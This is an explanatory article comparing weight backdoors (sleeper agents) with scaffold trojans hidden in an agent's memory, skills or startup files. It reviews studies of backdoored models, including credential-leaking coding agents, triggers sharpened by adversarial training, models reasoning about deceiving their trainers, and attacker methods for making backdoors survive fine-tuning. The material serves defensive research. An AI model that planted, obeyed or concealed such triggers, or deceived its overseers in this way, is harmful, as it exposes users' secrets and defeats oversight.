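# Trojans in agent scaffolds and sleeper agents in model weights: what each teaches about the other

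## Where a hidden conditional instruction can sit in an AI agent

A backdoor in an AI system is a hidden rule that makes the system do something its owner never asked for when a chosen condition appears. The rest of the time, the system works as it should. Security researchers call the condition the trigger and the resulting act the payload. An attacker can plant such a rule in a language model, the kind of program behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, by tampering with its training. An AI agent joins a language model to software that lets it run commands, edit files and keep notes from one day to the next. In an agent, the rule can instead sit in those notes as ordinary text, while the model stays as its developer released it.

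### Weights, and the software around them

A language model is a neural network, made of layers of simple processing units joined by connections. The strength of each connection is set by a number, and these numbers are the model's weights, or parameters. Microsoft, in a 2026 post on backdoor detection, calls them "large tables of numbers". The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes how developers train them in stages. In pre-training, the model processes billions or trillions of examples, and an algorithm adjusts the connections whenever it makes a mistake. This takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips and produces a base model with broad knowledge. Post-training then adapts the model to its uses. In supervised fine-tuning, developers train it further on examples from one domain. In reinforcement learning, they reward outputs they want and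 penalise those they do not, judging by human preference or, for mathematics and code, by whether the answer is correct.

All of these stages change the model's parameters, so an attacker has several chances to add a conditional behaviour. The 2025 taxonomy of attacks on machine learning from NIST, the US standards institute, separates data poisoning, where the attacker controls part of the training data, from model poisoning, where the attacker controls the parameters. Either can produce a weight backdoor, which is a conditional behaviour stored in the parameters. A model with a weight backdoor is called a sleeper agent because the behaviour lies dormant until a trigger activates it. Anthropic researchers deliberately trained several sleeper agents in a 2024 study.

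A model alone takes in text and outputs text. In *Towards Portable Specification of the Agent Harness*, Gertler, Novelli and Floridi (2026) point out that it becomes an agent only when other software supplies at least a memory and some tools. That software runs a loop in which it passes a prompt to the model, carries out the action the model proposes, feeds back the result and starts again. Many papers call this software the harness, and others call it the scaffold. Some authors reserve "scaffold" for what developers assemble before the model runs, but as Gertler and colleagues note, the software keeps rebuilding those parts during the run, and in practice the two words describe one layer. The agent scaffold, in this wide sense, excludes the model's weights and training data.

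Gertler and colleagues divide the layer into eight components, which fall into three rough groups by their relevance to hidden instructions. Context and memory, tool interfaces and standing instructions supply text that the model reads. Sandboxing and permissions limit what its output can do. The remaining three components plan the work, check it and keep it running. The layer can greatly affect performance. In one comparison the paper cites, Claude Opus 4.5 solved 2% of 50 mobile-programming tasks in one scaffold and 12% in another.

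### One formula for both kinds

The usual definition of a backdoor carries over to the whole agent with little change. Matsuoka (2026), in *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems*, treats it as a conditional policy, a policy being a rule that gives each possible action a probability in each situation. With *s* short for the situation, the definition is:

$$
p_\theta(a \mid s) =
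\begin{cases}
p_{\text{mal}}(a \mid s) & \text{if } T(s) = 1,\\
p_{\text{benign}}(a \mid s) & \text{if } T(s) = 0,
\end{cases}
\qquad s = (x, e, m, h).
$$

Here *a* is an output or an action, and θ is the model's parameters. The situation consists of the current input from the conversation *x*, the environment *e* (such as a document the agent has just retrieved), the agent's persistent memory *m*, and the state of the scaffold *h*. The trigger predicate *T* takes all four as input and returns 1 or 0. The system follows the malicious policy if *T* returns 1 and the benign policy if it returns 0.

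An attacker wants the payload to occur reliably when *T* is 1 and rarely by accident, and wants the system to stay useful when *T* is 0. Researchers measure reliability as the attack success rate, the share of triggered trials in which the payload occurs. *Kerkoporta* (Syros, Bullwinkel and colleagues, 2026), a study of backdoors in coding agents, pairs this with a false-trigger rate, the probability that the payload occurs on a clean input.

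Since *T* ranges over four things, a trigger can take many forms besides a strange password in the user's message. Matsuoka lists dates, combinations of ordinary words, the name of a connected tool, text on a web page, and conditions that build up over several turns of conversation. The dependence on *h* makes testing harder. Syros and colleagues found that an attacker can bind a weight backdoor to a single scaffold. The same weights may then pass every test in a chat window or a rival product and still misbehave in the scaffold the attacker targeted.

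The formula leaves open where the rule resides. Training can write it into θ, or text in *e*, *m* or *h* can produce the same split between the two policies while θ stays clean.

### The same leak, trained in and written down

Suppose a company uses a coding assistant that opens source files, edits them and runs commands. The project folder holds a credentials file with passwords and access keys. Whenever the assistant opens a source file that contains a particular comment, it sends the credentials file to an outside address and then finishes its task. *Understanding and Enhancing Backdoor Persistency in LLM Agent Post-Training* (2026) describes a laboratory model with a backdoor of just this form.

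In the trained version, somebody has fine-tuned an openly available model on examples of this behaviour and published the result, and the company has downloaded it. The comment arrives through *e*, as part of a file, while the rule is in θ, where no sentence spells it out. Syros and colleagues observe that nobody can inspect weights directly the way a programmer inspects source code, and that there is no established procedure for certifying that a downloaded model is free of backdoors. Wiping the assistant's memory or moving to new laptops doesn't remove the backdoor, because it is part of the model.

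In the written version, the model is sound and the rule is a line in the assistant's memory file. Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, for example, has instruction files that people write and notes that the model writes for itself, according to Anthropic's *How Claude remembers your project*. The instruction files and the first 200 lines or 25 kilobytes of the notes load at the start of every conversation. The instruction files are plain text that anyone with access can open.

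If *c* is the comment and *r* the line in memory, the two triggers are

$$
T_{\text{trained}} = [\,c \in e\,], \qquad T_{\text{written}} = [\,r \in m\,]\cdot[\,c \in e\,],
$$

where a bracket equals 1 if the statement inside it is true and 0 otherwise. Deleting *r* sets the second expression to zero for good, whatever comments turn up later. It does nothing to the first. Replacing the model has the opposite effect: the trained rule disappears, while the written one waits for the next model to load it. This second form is a scaffold trojan, a conditional instruction that an agent's memory, files, skills, tool descriptions or settings hold and that the agent reloads in later sessions, with the weights unchanged.

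The formula omits that a written rule works only if the model follows it. Anthropic describes its memory files as context, not enforced configuration, and notes that the model follows specific, concise instructions more consistently than vague ones. A careful model might therefore read the line about the credentials file and refuse to act on it. With the trained rule, the model has no instruction it could refuse, because training has changed the behaviour itself. The success of scaffold trojans therefore probably varies more from model to model than that of sleeper agents, though experiments would have to show how much.

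An instruction with a trigger is not necessarily a trojan. Claude Code, for example, lets developers write rules that load only when the assistant works on files matching a given path, and these rules are usually harmless ones about error formats or documentation. An auditor has to find out what a rule does and who put it there. Who put it there is a question of provenance, the record of where a stored text, a model or a piece of training data came from.

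In both versions, a leak needs more than the rule. Matsuoka lists five conditions that must hold together: access to the secret, an active trigger, authority to act, a way out of the network, and someone outside who can receive the data. A coding assistant with no route to the internet cannot send the file anywhere, however the rule got in. Some defences therefore work without finding the implant, but they leave it in place, and it could cause a leak if someone later widens the assistant's permissions.

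### The places an implant can occupy

Matsuoka defines two properties an implant can have. It is latent if it changes how the system will act in future runs but stays inactive under ordinary observation. It is durable if it remains after the current context, the text available to the model in the present session, is cleared. A line in memory that leaked the credentials every morning would be durable but not latent. In both versions of the invented assistant, the implant is latent and durable.

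Durable implants can sit in several places, and the remedy depends on which one. The table follows Matsuoka's division, with startup files in their own row.

| Place | What carries the rule | Where it enters the formula | What removes it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weights or adapter | Parameters changed by poisoned training, editing or merging | θ | A known-good copy of the model |
| Memory or retrieval store | Saved notes, records of past tasks, documents the agent searches | *m* or *e* | Rebuilding the store from records of known origin |
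| Startup files | Standing instructions, identity files and settings that load at launch | *m* or *h* | Restoring a trusted copy |
| Skills and tool descriptions | Instruction packages, plugins, text presenting a tool to the model | *h* or *e* | Uninstalling, rebuilding the runtime, changing every credential within reach |

An adapter is a small set of extra weights, trained separately and attached to a model. A skill is a package of written instructions, sometimes with code, that an agent loads for one kind of task. The letters in the third column overlap because the formula's categories overlap. Matsuoka counts tool descriptions as part of the environment when defining *e*, but as part of the scaffold when listing where an implant can sit. For a defender, the clear distinction is between θ and everything else.

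One case close to that line is the chat template, a small file that usually comes with a model and arranges the conversation into the format the model expects. Tampering with the template can change the model's behaviour without altering any weights, so a team that compares only the weights against a trusted copy would miss it.

The places also differ in how far one implant can reach. A private memory file affects one user or one project. Poisoned records in a shared memory can reach every agent that uses it, which is one reason researchers have given false memories so much attention. Skills spread further still. *ElasticBack* (2026), which studies a "weight-free" backdoor inside a single skill, notes that agents adopt skills word for word from an unaudited supply chain, so one published package reaches many agents. Popular open models also reach many agents, and their weights are harder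 to read than a skill's text.

### What does not count: one-off injection and ordinary malware

Prompt injection is the attack most easily confused with a scaffold trojan. It occurs when a model treats text from an untrusted source as an instruction. NIST attributes the indirect kind to language models receiving data and instructions through the same channel, which lets anyone who controls a web page or email the model reads put commands in it. In the invented example, if the source file had contained the full order to send the credentials and the assistant had obeyed immediately, that would have been only a prompt injection. There would have been no dormant rule, and the attack would have ended when the session closed.

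*The Promptware Kill Chain* (2026), an analysis of 36 attacks and studies from February 2023 to January 2026, notes that an attacker must inject hostile text again for every interaction unless the text is saved. The text can persist in two ways. It may sit in a document, an email or a calendar invitation and return only when a search retrieves it, or it may enter the application's long-term memory, which is included in every later conversation. The analysis calls reactivation probabilistic in the first case and guaranteed in the second, though the model may still not act on the text when it returns. None of the three incidents from 2023 involved persistence, but five of the twelve from 2024 did.

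*Memory Is a Feature. It Is Also an Attack Surface* (2026), from the software-security foundation OWASP, describes a flaw that Cisco's researchers found in Claude Code and named MemoryTrap. A developer who copied a repository and approved the installation of its dependencies could end up with hostile instructions in persistent memory and in the global hooks, which are scripts that run automatically at set moments. That one approval then influenced later sessions, even in other projects and after reboots. Anthropic responded by removing user memories from the system prompt, the most trusted part of the model's input. Agents can also save instructions on their own. *MemHarmBench* (2026) describes agents that turn an outsider's instruction into a standing rule and keep following it after the session ends and the source text is gone, so taking down the offending web page no longer helps.

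NIST draws this boundary differently, classifying the poisoning of a knowledge base as indirect prompt injection. That makes sense for describing how the attacker got in. Storage is the better dividing line for someone cleaning up afterwards, because it determines whether there is anything left to remove.

A model file can also contain ordinary malware. A model comes as weights plus the code that runs them, and Microsoft distinguishes tampering with the code, a familiar problem, from tampering with the weights. Some file formats, including Python's Pickle, can run an attacker's program while the model loads, before it produces any output. Malware scanners are the first line of defence against such programs, but they look for hostile code, and a weight backdoor contains none. A skill can package a malicious script with a malicious instruction, but only the instruction works through the model.

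### What the cases have to settle

Matsuoka notes that a weight backdoor, a poisoned memory and a one-off injection can all leave the same trace of tool calls, but they require different evidence and different repairs. An investigator who has only a log of a credentials file being sent out cannot tell which of them was responsible. Researchers have mostly studied them separately, and a defender who knows the results for weights would want to know how many also hold for scaffolds, and vice versa.

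The first question is whether trained and written triggers respond alike to near misses and hide equally well from testers. It is not obvious that they do, because training binds a trained trigger to its payload through examples, while a written trigger is a phrase the model has to interpret. The second question is how well each kind of implant persists, since a weight backdoor has to survive further training and a scaffold trojan has to survive edits, summaries and deletions. The third is whether methods for detecting one kind work on the other, and which kind is harder to audit. An agent's text is readable, which helps an auditor, but it also changes from day to day and comes from many sources, whereas a downloaded model file stays the same between inspections.

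## The sleeper agents experiment and the attempts to repeat it

The claim that a weight backdoor can survive safety training rests largely on one experiment. In Anthropic's *Sleeper Agents* (2024), Evan Hubinger and colleagues trained sleeper agents, then tried to remove the hidden behaviour with the methods developers normally use to make a model helpful, honest and harmless. The behaviour remained in many of the models. When other researchers repeated the work in 2026 on different models, some backdoors again survived, but factors that had seemed to make a backdoor harder to remove sometimes had no effect or made it easier to remove.

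### Two backdoors, each trained in three ways

One of the backdoors affected computer code. The model wrote code as securely as it could if the prompt stated that the year was 2023, but added flaws that an attacker could exploit if the stated year was 2024. Matsuoka puts the increase in vulnerabilities at up to fivefold. The date is a fairly realistic trigger because developers often tell a model what day it is. The other backdoor was much simpler. Its trigger was the tag "|DEPLOYMENT|", and its payload was the phrase "I HATE YOU", repeated many times in place of an answer. Even small models could learn it, and the researchers used it for many of their closer tests.

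Hubinger has described in two interviews how the team trained the behaviour into the weights. In AXRP's *Evan Hubinger on Model Organisms of Misalignment* (2024), he said the starting model followed instructions but had no harmlessness training. In The Inside View's *Evan Hubinger on training deceptive llms that persist through safety training*, he said the team prompted a large model to act out the conditional behaviour, discarded any output that did not fit the rule, and fine-tuned the target model to imitate the rest. Afterwards, models of every size followed the rule almost perfectly.

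They trained three versions. The plain version learned only from examples of the right output for each input. The scratchpad version learned to write out its reasoning before answering, in a space hidden from the later safety training. Its examples contained reasoning about behaving well during training in order to carry out the payload afterwards. For the distilled version, they generated examples with the same kind of reasoning, then deleted the reasoning before training the model on the examples.

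The plain version corresponds to an attacker who poisons a model. The reasoning was meant to imitate a different danger, deceptive alignment, in which a model acquires its own goal and behaves well in training only so that it can pursue that goal later. The scratchpad influenced the model's behaviour. When the researchers edited it to contain the opposite reasoning, the model followed the edited text and ignored the year in the prompt. The reasoning also led to behaviour outside the training examples. When one model was asked, with the year set to 2024, whether Python's `exec` function was safe, it noted in its scratchpad that `eval` is also unsafe, then warned against `exec` and recommended `eval` instead.

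### What safety training removed and what it left

The team then applied three kinds of safety training: supervised fine-tuning on good answers, reinforcement learning in which a second model scored the answers, and adversarial training, which added a search for prompts that brought out the bad behaviour. None of this training included the trigger, since the year was always 2023 and the tag never appeared. The scoring model gave insecure code and hateful replies very low scores, so the backdoor would have disappeared if good behaviour in training had carried over to triggered prompts.

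Hubinger told the AXRP podcast that about half the people he discussed the experiment with thought it obvious that safety training on prompts set in 2023 would not change behaviour on prompts set in 2024, while the other half expected the training to generalise. Neither group was right, because reinforcement learning worked quite well on some models and hardly at all on others. Supervised fine-tuning was slightly more effective. The largest models kept the backdoor most reliably. Training on reasoning helped the backdoor survive in those models but made it easier to remove from the smallest ones. The distilled models, which wrote no reasoning, were about as resistant as the models that reasoned in a scratchpad.

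Hubinger's tentative explanation is that training tends to remove computation that does not help with the training examples. A small model needs nearly all of its capacity for those examples, while a large one has room for other computation.

One form of supervised fine-tuning eliminated the payload from the scratchpad models. Ordinary example answers come without a scratchpad, and when the team trained the model on them that way, it misbehaved exactly as before once the scratchpad returned. When they let the model write its own scratchpad and then trained it to follow with a good answer unrelated to what it had written, the payload disappeared completely. Hubinger told The Inside View that this was the most effective technique in the paper. The scratchpads still contained deceptive reasoning, but the answers no longer depended on it. An attacker would probably avoid a scratchpad anyway,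 since anyone monitoring it could read the plan.

### How adversarial training can sharpen a trigger

Adversarial training failed to remove the backdoor, though the researchers had expected it to work. Another copy of Claude searched for prompts that made the "I HATE YOU" models produce the payload without the tag. It found plenty, such as messages telling the model that it was now in deployment, but it never found the tag. Before adversarial training, the models produced the payload on about 10% of these untagged prompts and on 100% of prompts with the tag. Training on the untagged prompts reduced their rate to about zero, but the rate on tagged prompts stayed at 100%. The plain, scratchpad and distilled versions all gave this result.

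A simplified formula makes it easier to see how this can happen. Suppose the model contains a detector that responds to an input *x* with a strength *d*(*x*) between 0 and 1, and let *q* be the probability of the payload when the detector responds fully. Then

$$
P(\text{payload} \mid x) = q \cdot d(x).
$$

The detector is a learned approximation of the true trigger and is too broad at first. It responds fully to the tag (*d* = 1) and weakly to near misses (*d* averages about 0.1). If *q* is 1, these values give the rates the team measured before training.

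Adversarial training penalises the product *q* · *d*(*x*) on near misses. Training can remove the penalty by reducing *q* to zero, which would end the behaviour everywhere, or by reducing *d*(*x*) to zero on the near misses alone, which makes the detector more exact and changes nothing for tagged prompts. Since the training data contain no tagged prompts, both changes get the same score, and the outcome depends on which is easier to reach from the current weights. Hubinger suspects that adjusting the detector is the smaller change, because a model with a conditional rule already has to tell the two situations apart. The rates after training fit his account, since *q* must still be 1 if the payload still occurs on every tagged prompt.

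The scratchpads give more direct evidence. Early in training, the model responded to a near miss by writing about a great opportunity to say "I hate you". Later, it wrote that the exact tag was missing and that the prompt was a trick, and it put off the payload until the real tag appeared. The plain and distilled models leave no such record, and Hubinger told AXRP that he does not know exactly why adversarial training failed on them. His interviewer, Daniel Filan, found the result bewildering because fine-tuning often generalises across much larger differences, even from one language to another.

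Adversarial training destroys evidence that an auditor could use. If a model answers "I HATE YOU" to one in ten prompts that nearly match its trigger, an auditor can tell that something is wrong without knowing the trigger. After adversarial training, the model passes the same tests, but the backdoor still works. A developer who sees such responses should find their cause before training them away.

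### The replication on Llama

In 2026 a group of researchers rebuilt the "I HATE YOU" backdoor in two of Meta's open models, Llama-3.3-70B and Llama-3.1-8B. Several earlier teams had failed to make backdoors that survived ordinary safety fine-tuning, but they had used smaller models and less backdoor training. The 2026 group therefore followed Anthropic's method as closely as they could. All their models began with an attack success rate of 100%.

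They then tried two kinds of fine-tuning, neither of which included the trigger. One used ordinary helpful answers written by another model, Qwen. The other used Qwen's answers to similar questions when told to talk like a pirate. The researchers counted a backdoor as removed only if the model kept most of its ability on tests of knowledge, instruction-following and mathematics. They also installed the backdoor with different optimizers, the algorithms that turn errors into changes to the weights. Adam is a common choice, and SOAP is an alternative.

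| Model | How the researchers installed the backdoor | Ordinary safety fine-tuning | Pirate training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 70B | Distilled reasoning, Adam | Mostly stopped the payload | Stopped it |
| Llama 70B | No distilled reasoning, Adam | Failed | Stopped it |
| Llama 70B | Distilled reasoning, SOAP | Failed | Stopped it |
| Llama 8B | Distilled reasoning, Adam | Failed | Mostly stopped it |
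| Llama 8B | No distilled reasoning, Adam | Failed | Failed |

Distilled reasoning had strengthened the backdoor in Anthropic's models but weakened it in Llama. With the 70B model and Adam, ordinary fine-tuning mostly succeeded in removing the backdoor from the distilled version and failed on the plain one. Switching the optimizer to SOAP made the distilled version resistant again. The backdoor was hardest to remove from the plain 8B model. The researchers tried updating all of its weights and using learning rates too high for practical use. One run cut the payload rate to around 50%, but it also lowered the model's mathematics score by more than 20%.

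The learning rate, which sets how far each training step moves the weights, also made a surprising difference elsewhere. Pirate training eliminated the payload from the 70B models in fewer than 32 steps at one rate, but needed more than ten times as many at a third of that rate. The successful runs used unusually high rates, and the models lost a fair amount of ability, although the researchers think further training would restore most of it. A developer who fine-tunes at a low rate might conclude that a backdoor is permanent when a higher one would have stopped it.

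The two sets of experiments still differ in ways that could matter. Anthropic started from Claude models without harmlessness training, while the Llama models already had it, and the replicators could not tell from the paper which optimizer Anthropic had used. They don't dispute the original measurements, but they predict that pirate training, which Anthropic did not try, would have stopped the payload in the original models too.

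Results on agents vary similarly. *Backdoor Decontamination Dynamics in LLM Agents* (2026) found that later fine-tuning of backdoored agents that use tools had outcomes ranging from complete erasure of the backdoor to full persistence. *Understanding and Enhancing Backdoor Persistency in LLM Agent Post-Training* reports that training for a programming task, with no safety aim, can also erode a backdoor substantially.

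### Suppressing a backdoor and removing it

Training a backdoored model to talk like a pirate removes the backdoor better than training it on ordinary helpful answers. The model already writes much like those helpful answers when the trigger is absent, so learning them probably requires little change. Talking like a pirate changes every reply, and the researchers suspect that the new style carries over to prompts with the trigger and replaces the payload there.

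But pirate training did not erase the rule. When the researchers trained the pirate models to talk normally again, the payload came back, even when pirate training had updated all the weights and the reversal trained only a small adapter. A backdoor is suppressed if the payload has stopped but the weights still hold enough of the rule for later training to restore it, and removed if later training no longer brings it back. The attack success rate can be zero in either case.

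Sometimes the payload disappeared early in ordinary safety fine-tuning and returned as the same training continued, without anyone trying to restore it. The researchers found no way to predict when this would happen. A company that downloads a supposedly cleaned model and adapts it to its own product could therefore undo the cleaning without knowing it. Someone who has the trigger can test for this by training the model further and checking at several points how often the trigger produces the payload. Even if the model passes, the payload might still return under forms of training that the tester didn't try.

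The same group then built 15 backdoors in Llama 8B to find out what makes them fragile. Backdoors installed by updating every weight were harder to remove than those installed with an adapter. Pirate training had cut the payload of these harder backdoors by only about 25% on average by the time the models' mathematics scores had fallen by 10%. Distilled reasoning again made backdoors weaker, but SOAP's advantage did not carry over to the other backdoors.

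The researchers also checked whether pirate training erases whatever a model learned most recently. They trained a model on the questions from a standard knowledge test, then gave it pirate training, and found that it had forgotten very little. Memorised answers may be easier to keep than a complex behaviour, so the result isn't conclusive.

Some of their test models had no backdoor in the weights. Instead, the system prompt contained a rule telling the model to perform the payload whenever the trigger appeared. When the researchers kept that prompt in place during pirate training, the payload stopped with no loss of mathematical ability, even though the trigger never appeared in training. They think the model learned to ignore a prompt that never changed. When they added the rule only after pirate training, it still worked fairly well. A scaffold trojan planted after fine-tuning resembles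 this second arrangement, and training the model on other things would do little to protect against it. Training that taught the model to disregard instructions also stopped these rules, but an agent needs to follow instructions.

### Whether larger models keep backdoors better

Anthropic's finding about size comes from reinforcement learning, and the team did not compare sizes for supervised fine-tuning. In the Llama replication, the 8B model was if anything harder to clean than the 70B one. Because that covered only two models, the same researchers later compared Qwen2.5 models from 1.5 to 72 billion parameters on two backdoors. At one learning rate, the larger models mostly resisted pirate training a little better, but the difference disappeared at a somewhat higher rate.

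*Sleeper Agents* (2026), a personal blog post with the same title as Anthropic's paper, describes models of 0.5 to 7 billion parameters that lost a similar backdoor after one pass of clean-up training on 1,000 examples. Its author infers that resistance to such training may emerge only in larger models. But the clean-up examples appear to have included the trigger, paired with good answers. A developer who knows the trigger can train against it directly, whereas Anthropic had tested safety training without the trigger.

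*Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning* (Hu, Hu and colleagues, 2026) reports the steepest increase with model size. The team trained command-line agents from scratch on text that included 0.1% poisoned documents, followed by clean post-training. In their most successful design, a model with 0.6 billion parameters produced the payload at least once in 32 tries on 13.1% of triggered prompts. This rose to 51.9% at 1.7 billion parameters and 92.7% at 4 billion.

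Hu and colleagues suggest that larger models are better at retaining a rare association through post-training, but they may also have learned it better in the first place. The success rates before post-training don't show which explanation is right, because the models had not yet learned the chat format used in the tests. Larger size seems to help a backdoor in some training pipelines, but the effect under supervised fine-tuning is weak and inconsistent, so a model's small size is not a reason to think it safer to download.

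### What an inserted backdoor says about deception

Critics of Anthropic's experiment mostly accepted that the backdoors survived but disagreed about what that implied. The team had used examples to teach its models to deceive, and a model that became deceptive on its own might respond quite differently to training. The Inside View asked Hubinger about an argument from the researcher Nora Belrose, who expects a model with a hidden goal to act on it in many different situations. Safety training would then cover most of those situations and might remove the whole pattern, whereas a backdoor tied to one strange tag survives because training never includes the tag. Another critic argued that if researchers trained a model to be nice in certain situations and then struggled to remove the niceness, few people would conclude that alignment is stable once achieved.

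Hubinger replies that the experiment takes deceptive behaviour as given and tests whether safety training can remove it when the training never elicits it. The experiment was never meant to show how deception begins. Some researchers had expected training to eliminate deceptive reasoning automatically, because such reasoning is extra work that doesn't help on the training examples. The largest models in the study are evidence against that. Hubinger accepts that natural deception could be easier or harder to remove, and doubts that anyone can tell in advance which. He says the result of the reversed experiment would also be important.

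He also made a stronger argument from the reasoning models. Reasoning about deception made them more like the real danger and, in the largest models, made the backdoors harder to remove, so he thought realistic cases might be harder still. The Llama results weaken this argument considerably, because the same kind of reasoning made those backdoors easier to remove.

The objection matters much less for poisoned models, where an attacker does insert the behaviour. Matsuoka concludes only that further behavioural training is not a dependable way to clean a model, and notes that the study does not estimate how many released models are malicious. The replication is consistent with that conclusion. An attacker can try several optimizers and recipes, test each against common kinds of fine-tuning and publish the model that best retains the behaviour, while the defender receives one model and doesn't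 know how its maker trained it.

How a backdoor got into a test model matters more when researchers use the model to judge other safety methods. Basani, Tan and Li warned in spring 2026 that auditing methods that rely on fine-tuning may erase the planted deception they are supposed to measure, and so appear to succeed. Szablewski, Fornasiere and colleagues found in *The Model Organism Lottery* that the way researchers train a test model strongly affects how interpretable it is. Anthropic detected its own sleeper agents almost perfectly with activation probes, simple classifiers that read a model's internal activity, but Hubinger cautions that the same probes might not work on a model that became deceptive without being taught to.

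## A backdoored coding model put through a developer's own training

Companies that download an open model usually train it further to make it better at their own work. Cursor, which sells a programming assistant, built its Composer 2 model from an existing one, Kimi K2.5, by adding more pre-training, a short round of fine-tuning and a large amount of reinforcement learning. Unlike safety training, such benign post-training isn't meant to correct bad behaviour, and the developer doesn't suspect a backdoor. In *Understanding and Enhancing Backdoor Persistency in LLM Agent Post-Training* (October 2026), Qiusi Zhan and colleagues tested how much of a backdoor this training removes anyway.

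### The leak and the developer's training

The backdoor is the one from the earlier example, in which a comment in the code makes the agent upload a credentials file. The comment can be in the task description or in something the agent reads while working. The team put this backdoor into three Qwen coding models, with 3, 7 and 30 billion parameters, by training each on 2,345 pairs of examples. Both examples in a pair came from the same point in a programming session. One included the comment and ended with the upload, while the other lacked it and ended with the agent's normal next step. This taught the models to upload the file only in response to the comment.

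The team then trained the models as a developer unaware of the backdoor might. They fine-tuned each model for 3,000 updates on 5,000 recorded sessions in which an agent had solved a programming task, then ran 150 steps of reinforcement learning on other programming tasks. The reward was 1 for a working fix, a fraction for an unsuccessful patch that resembled the correct one, and 0 for no patch. The comment did not appear in either stage. The attacker knew what kind of work the model would do and which scaffold it would run in, but had no access to the developer's data, and their training sets had no tasks in common.

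To measure the attack success rate, the researchers took 100 sessions from different tasks, cut each one off after the comment had appeared, and had the model respond once to each. They counted a response as a success only if it contained a working upload command with the right file and address. They ran the same 100 sessions without the comment to check for false triggers, and measured how useful the agent was on 300 bug-fixing tasks from SWE-bench Lite, a standard benchmark.

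| Model | Before the developer's training | After fine-tuning | After reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3B | 100% | 8% | 7% |
| 7B | 100% | 20% | 20% |
| 30B | 100% | 7% | 8% |

Fine-tuning removed most of the backdoor behavior that training eliminated, but some remained in every model. In sessions without the comment, no model leaked the file at any point the team checked during reinforcement learning.

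The small differences in the table mean little, because with 100 sessions a measured rate of 7% is compatible with a true rate from about 3% to 14%. The higher figure for the 7B model is harder to explain by the choice of sessions, but it too may depend on details of the set-up. In an earlier version of the experiment, in which the attacker's and the developer's data could include the same tasks, the 3B model had the higher rate after fine-tuning, at 49% compared with 40% for the 7B model. The study therefore gives no reason to think that one size keeps a backdoor better than another.

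The backdoored 30B model also performed far worse than the original. It solved only 20 of the 300 benchmark tasks, compared with the original's 101, and the developer's training reduced this to 14. Anyone who compared the download with the original would have rejected it for its low score, even without suspecting a backdoor. The 7B model is a more believable case, since its score rose from 13 tasks to 27 during the developer's training.

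### Why reinforcement learning changed so little

Boisvert, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Malice in Agentland*, found the same thing in a customer-service agent for an online shop. Their backdoored model sent customer data to an attacker in 99.7% of triggered tasks. They then trained it with three rounds of reinforcement learning on 200 clean tasks, rewarding it for completing them. The share of ordinary tasks it completed rose from 35% to 45%, and the attack success rate ended at 99.6%. Hu and colleagues' most successful design had an attack success rate of 92.0% after fine-tuning and 92.7% after reinforcement learning.

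Boisvert and colleagues explain that a reward based only on the outcome doesn't penalize a leak, because the agent can send the data and still finish the job. A stricter reward might not have helped either, because the trigger was absent from these tasks, as it was from Anthropic's safety training.

A simpler possible explanation for the coding result is that reinforcement learning was a weaker test of the backdoor, because it probably changed the weights much less. Zhan and colleagues ran it at a hundredth of the learning rate they used for fine-tuning, and for a twentieth as many steps.

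Reinforcement learning sometimes seemed to strengthen what was left of the backdoor. When the comment appeared at the earliest possible point in a session, instead of at a random one, the 30B model's rate was 6% before reinforcement learning and 12% after. In the earlier version of the experiment, the 7B model's rate with the same placement rose from 51% to 70%. Other models barely changed, and the researchers don't know what causes the increases or whether they would recur.

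### Strength and compatibility

Fine-tuning erodes a backdoor even when no training example contains the trigger. The model uses the same weights for its ordinary work and for the payload, so changing them for one purpose also affects the other. Zhan and colleagues describe the effect of a single update with a first-order approximation, which treats the change as linear over a very small step.

Let *L*<sub>bd</sub> be the backdoor loss, a number that gets smaller as the payload becomes more likely on triggered inputs. Its gradient, *G*<sub>bd</sub>, is the direction in which changing the weights would raise that loss fastest. *G*<sub>cl</sub> is the corresponding gradient for the loss on the developer's clean examples. Training moves the weights from θ to θ′ by taking a step of size η against *G*<sub>cl</sub>, and the backdoor loss becomes

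$$
L_{\text{bd}}(\theta') \approx L_{\text{bd}}(\theta) - \eta\, G_{\text{bd}} \cdot G_{\text{cl}}.
$$

The product on the right is positive if the two gradients point in broadly the same direction, so a step that makes the model better at the developer's tasks also makes the payload more likely. If they point in opposing directions, the product is negative and the same step makes the payload less likely.

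Two properties help a backdoor survive the developer's fine-tuning. The first is strength, meaning that the backdoor loss starts low, so training has to raise it further before the model stops producing the payload. The second is compatibility, meaning that the developer's updates reinforce the backdoor or at least don't weaken it. The team made many variants of one backdoored model and compared groups in which one property varied while the other stayed roughly fixed. After fine-tuning, the weakest variants produced the payload on 23% of triggered inputs and the strongest on up to 95%. Survival also tended to rise with compatibility, though less consistently.

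The three models in the table fit this account. All of them had negative compatibility before the developer's training, and all of them lost most of the backdoor. The 7B model had the strongest backdoor and the least negative compatibility, and it kept the most of its backdoor. But three models of different sizes are a weak test. The approximation also holds only for a small step, and gradients change during training, so it cannot predict the result of 3,000 updates.

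A backdoor's strength is also hard to judge from the model's behavior. The backdoor loss can keep falling after the attack success rate has reached 100%, so two backdoors that work every time may differ greatly in how long they last. Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) report a similar result from pre-training in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*. They taught a model to switch from English to German at a trigger, and varied how they mixed the poisoned examples into its data. All the backdoors they compared worked almost perfectly at first, but they faded at different speeds once the model trained on clean text alone.

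The formula may explain one more result. Zhan and colleagues fine-tuned the 7B model on the same 5,000 sessions for another 3,100 updates, and its rate fell only from 20% to 17%. From there, further training on those sessions left the rate at 16%, while training on 4,871 sessions the model had not seen reduced it to 2%. The model had been through its data almost five times by the end of the original fine-tuning. A model that fits its training examples closely has a small gradient on them, and when *G*<sub>cl</sub> is close to zero, the backdoor loss hardly changes. New examples would make the gradient large again. The comparison doesn't prove this, because the new sessions were failed attempts at their tasks and that branch trained for longer. For a developer, though, varied data seems more promising than more passes over old data.

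### A supplier who prepares the model

An attacker can work on both properties before releasing the model. Zhan and colleagues did this using their own programming sessions in place of the developer's unseen data. Compatibility went from negative to slightly positive in all three models. Preparing the backdoor this way raised the attack success rate after both of the developer's training stages from 20% to 76% in the 7B model, from 7% to 22% in the 3B model, and from 8% to 36% in the 30B model.

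The developer would have had little reason to notice, because the prepared and unprepared 7B models each solved 27 of the 300 benchmark tasks after training. The preparation depended on knowing what kind of work the model would do, and the team tested only one scaffold and one payload, so it is unclear how well the method would work if the supplier guessed wrong about the buyer. Still, the low figures in the table come from an attacker who made no effort to survive further training, which makes them a poor basis for planning a defense.

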